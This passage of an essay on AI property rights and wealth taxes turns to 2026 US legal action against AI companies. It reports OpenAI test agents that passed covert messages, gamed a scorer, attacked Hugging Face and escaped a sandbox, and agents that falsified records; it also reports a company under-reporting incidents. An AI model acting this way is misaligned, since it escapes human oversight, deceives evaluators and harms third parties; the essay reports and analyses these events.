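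The essay therefore recommends almost the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein propose. It says people should use only AI that works on limited tasks under human direction, and should prevent the creation of systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. The disagreement is partly about what is possible. The essay finds little economic reason to build fully independent AI, whereas Salib and Goldstein think the leading companies are racing to build it. If governments could prevent such systems, it would be safer not to create a class of owners that never dies and hardly spends. But denying the systems any property would leave them with nothing to lose by attacking if governments could not prevent them.

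### If nobody's share ever changes

Other writers fear that ownership would change too little. Scott Alexander sums up this argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can get rich by working or having a good idea. If everyone also has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return on their savings, so whoever is rich when this begins stays rich, and so do their descendants.

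Suppose one person owns 91 of a total of 100, and nine others own 1 each. If everyone earns 20 per cent a year and reinvests all of it, each fortune will be 6.19 times as large after ten years. The richest person will have 563 and the others 6.19 each, so the richest will still own 91 per cent of the total, as they would after a thousand years. Everyone becomes richer, but over the ten years the gap between the richest person and each of the others grows from 90 to 557.

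Now add a tax of 2 per cent of everyone's wealth at the end of each year, and divide the money equally among the ten.

| After ten years | No tax | 2 per cent tax, shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Richest person's wealth | 563 | 472 |
| Each other person's wealth | 6.19 | 16.4 |
| Richest person's share | 91% | 76% |

Under a small tax, the richest person's share falls below half after 35 years, even though that person's wealth grows every year. Such a tax can therefore reduce inequality that would otherwise stay frozen, provided that it does not lower investment much and the rich cannot move their wealth where it cannot be taxed. The argument for frozen inequality assumes that people would transform everything except the rules of ownership, an assumption Alexander mocks in his title.

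Equal returns are also unlikely. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* draws on the economist Thomas Piketty's point that the rich save a larger share of their income and earn more on what they save. Between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. If the richest person in the example earned 20 per cent a year and the others 15, that person's share would rise from 91 to about 98 per cent in 35 years. Good AI advisers might reduce this advantage by giving small savers the skill that only large funds can now afford, but they could not make poor people save as large a share of their income as rich people do.

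The fear of a freeze conflicts with the landowner comparison, in which newcomers overtake the old rich. Which is closer to the truth may depend on whether AI can own property. If it cannot, there may be few newcomers, since no person could outwork or outthink the machines the rich already own. If it can, there will be many newcomers, but the wealth that rich families lose will go to AI systems, not to poorer people.

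### Where secure property and self-government conflict

A tax on wealth lets a majority take part of what a minority owns. It differs from the Stuart kings' seizures because an elected legislature passes it in advance and it applies to everyone in the same position. But these protections do not limit the rate, since a law taking 95 per cent of every fortune above a certain size would still apply to everyone in the same position.

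Voters could put property beyond the reach of ordinary laws, for instance in a constitution that AI systems would also have to obey. This may be people's best legal defence against AI, but it could also make today's inequality permanent, because the same clause would protect the richest families' wealth from voters. In the 1920s, German courts used the constitution's property clause to stop an elected parliament from taking a former duke's estates.

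If AIs own property, a different conflict arises, between voters' freedom to tax them and the need to keep peace with them. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation on whether AI should vote. They note that foreign companies and immigrants who are not citizens own property safely in many countries without a vote, because a government that taxed them to ruin would lose the benefit of having them. But voters do not always act so sensibly. If they taxed away 90 per cent of an AI's gain from each trade, it would keep 0.3 instead of 3, and would need 16,667 trades instead of 1,667 before peace benefited it more than an attack. Voters who understood this might keep the tax low out of fear, and would then no longer be governing themselves freely.

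If AI systems could vote, they might outnumber people. People living on old investments would then resemble Britain's landowners after 1884, a wealthy minority doing little of the work. An AI majority could legally tax them, as British voters taxed the landowners.

One compromise would give the strongest protection to a fixed amount of property per person, enough to live on comfortably, and leave larger fortunes open to taxation by an electorate that kept a human majority. Voters could still correct extreme inequality without putting anyone's home or basic income at risk. The compromise would still need courts and officials able to enforce it against owners, human or AI, who might by then control most of the economy.

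## American law and the AI companies in 2026

In 2026 states, private groups and federal agencies challenged the leading AI companies, and one of those companies sued the government. The cases were an early test of whether American courts could make the owners of powerful AI obey the law. Most were undecided in early December. The important questions in each are whether the rule applied to everyone in the same position, whether anyone enforced it in time, and whether it bound the government as well as the companies.

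### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a particular weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages in a system for installing software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board.

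Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they believed, apparently wrongly, that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. An attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began on 11 July. About 700 of the agents joined it, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the group. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall called this "rational sacrifice". Hall studies the political economy of superintelligence at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Such close cooperation would undermine Assadi's case for property rights, but the attack is only limited evidence that AI systems in general would cooperate this closely, because these agents ran on a few models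 and many shared the same problem.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly a day later, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests.

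### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance, the legal term for an activity that harms or endangers the community at large. No court has yet tested these claims.

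Bonta relies on two general laws that cover unfair business practices and nuisances of every kind. California passed both long before anyone built an AI agent. OpenAI objects to how he used them. A spokesman told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

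A prosecutor who enforces a general law against only one offender can misuse it for personal ends. But enforcement has to begin with one case, and the attack on Hugging Face was unusually serious and well documented. Bonta also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI's objection will grow stronger if California never acts against another company for similar incidents.

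California sued OpenAI even though it also had a financial reason not to. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state's AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. As in the argument about oil states, a government that depends on a few companies might be expected to treat them gently. California may have sued because voters elect the attorney general directly. The suit also threatens little of the state's revenue, since it asks for safer testing rather than for OpenAI to close.

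The fines might be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and it names two, the OpenAI Foundation and the company the foundation controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which a company of OpenAI's size would hardly notice. A court could instead count each person whom OpenAI misled, and a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the unlawful practices and to change how it tests models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to change the testing would probably matter more than a fine.

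The case could also reveal information that OpenAI has kept private. The company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when California sued, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general.

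Investigators who enter a company by invitation have less power than a court, which can order the company to produce its records whether or not it will cooperate in future. OpenAI chose the dates that METR's team could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any important removals in the report. But they acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

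### Attempts to stop development

Four nonprofit groups sought much more on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division and asked a San Francisco judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. They rely on the same unfair competition law as Bonta, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They claim the right to sue because, they say, the threat from AI forced them to divert money and staff from other work. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

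This suit treats the leading companies alike, so it comes closer to generality than Bonta's. But the plaintiffs are asking one state judge to settle a question of national policy, and the order would not cover other developers in the United States or abroad. They quote the companies' own leaders on the danger, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Such remarks help to show that the companies knew of a risk, but not that California's legislature meant a law on unfair competition to let a judge halt an industry.

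Other states have asked for narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states, which sued in October, want OpenAI to stop developing AI that improves itself unless the company can ensure that the systems share human values. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a company has met this condition.

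California and Delaware already had special power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. In October 2025 their attorneys general let it reorganise its business as a company with shareholders, on condition that the nonprofit foundation kept control and that a safety committee of the foundation could halt the release of a model. These conditions bind only OpenAI, since its main competitors did not start as charities. They did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, in which an unreleased OpenAI research model played the leading role.

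The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also using its existing powers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* adds that people at other AI companies received similar demands, so the inquiry appears fairly even-handed. But President Trump weakened the commission's independence from the White House by dismissing its two Democratic members in 2025, and the White House was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

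### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted companies to allow "all lawful uses". The talks broke down, and in February 2026 he and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering national security. In early March the Pentagon formally named the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that contractors must now certify that they do not use Claude in military work.

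The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| Law | What it covers | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Adversaries who may sabotage or maliciously subvert systems | Federal district court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the label was unlawful |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate covered technology | Federal appeals court, Washington | Judges upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September |

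PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a column sympathetic to the Pentagon, describes this difference. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling and did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. Under the broader law, the result depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (decision quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

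The court also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. The majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused the contract terms. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' military work, while civilian agencies can still use it.

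The Pentagon has a serious argument that civilian control means little if a supplier can veto a lawful operation, since voters can remove a president but not a company's managers. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a government unhappy with a contract can buy from someone else. The label went further by restricting what other companies could buy.

The broader law covers "any person", but this general wording offers much less protection than it suggests, because officials can choose whom to apply the law to. Nearly all AI models refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could apply the label to almost any AI company that resists its terms. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive it.

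Courts partly restrained the government. Lin blocked a wider ban on Claude in the spring, and her August ruling went against the president's policy. But the Pentagon needed to win under only one of the two laws to keep Claude out of its work. Anthropic was also only one company, and the Pentagon could turn to other AI suppliers, whereas many officials refused to work for Kapp in 1920.

### Three bills in Congress

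Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI by early December. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary vetting of new models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act are stricter. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

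| Bill | Main check on companies | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations, licensed by the government, audit companies | Development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) |
| MONITOR Act | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model | Release of a model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond a set limit |

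The FRONTIER Act requires more of large developers than of small ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor as saying it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. The law can still be general if size really affects the danger and the threshold applies to every developer that crosses it. It would not be general if Congress chose the threshold to catch one unpopular company.

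Much less is settled about who would restrain the regulator. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development, with civil or criminal penalties if it did not comply. Because the president can dismiss the secretary at will, a president could press for an order against a company they were in a dispute with, or protect one they favoured. Companies could challenge an order in court, but the Anthropic ruling suggests that judges may defer when the government says national security is at stake.

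States could act if a federal regulator did nothing, since none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That was a late change. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have blocked for three years any state laws on how companies build AI models. It would have left general consumer-protection laws in place, so California could probably still have brought a case like the one against OpenAI. But the state would have lost more specific safety laws and had to wait until after an incident to act.

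### Is the law too slow?

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Start of the Hugging Face attack to California's suit | 4 months |
| Pentagon's formal label to the appeals ruling | More than 6 months |
| First draft of the FRONTIER Act (4 June) to early December | 6 months, and still not law |
| Passage of the SAFE AI Act to the start of most of its measures | 18 months |

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, had two successors by the day after California went to court at the latest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with its rivals on 17 November, and GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier. At this rate, OpenAI would release about nine more models in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. A rule written around one model's abilities could be out of date before anyone enforced it.

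Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so release dates understate the problem. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. A law that requires approval only before release would not cover a model that a company keeps to itself, even if the model gives the company a large advantage or escapes during testing. Inspectors inside companies could see more, which is the best argument for that part of the SAFE AI Act.

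Companies are often slow to stop an agent. On 20 September, according to the complaint, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that she was not sure there would be another warning "before it's too late".

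Some delays come more from secrecy than from the courts. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after outside researchers had found them. The FRONTIER Act includes a duty to report incidents quickly, which would let courts and regulators start sooner.

A lawsuit can also change what a company does before a judge decides anything. After Florida's September request, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The attack, concerns among OpenAI's staff and public pressure may also have contributed to the pause. Still, the time to a final judgment is a poor measure of how quickly the law can affect a company that expects to lose.

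### Could AI speed up the law?

AI could help courts and legislatures work faster, and help citizens scrutinise companies and officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that society will be safer if many people have access to AI and can use it to prepare for disruption, much as seat belts and better roads made cars safer. OpenAI sells AI, so it profits from this conclusion. The argument is also weaker if the public gets much less capable systems than the companies use.

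For METR's investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI, with about $400,000 worth of free computing, and used AI to analyse the 70,000 messages and about 1,300 long records of what individual agents had done. Reading the messages alone would have taken one person 29 weeks, at one message a minute for 40 hours a week. The investigators thought the analysis would have been completely infeasible by hand in the time they had.

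The team could not fully trust the result because their main tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and they were not confident they would have noticed if it lied. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records that the team checked for this. A court that relied on AI to examine such evidence would want a second system from a different developer, and people to check the most important findings against the original records.

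Faster reading and drafting would also leave many of the delays of 2026 in place. The first draft of the FRONTIER Act covered so much that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so it had to be split into 11 bills. Senators postponed a vote on their own AI package because the two parties could not agree. The House then left Washington for the midterm elections. In California, the attorney general was waiting for OpenAI to describe incidents the company already knew about.
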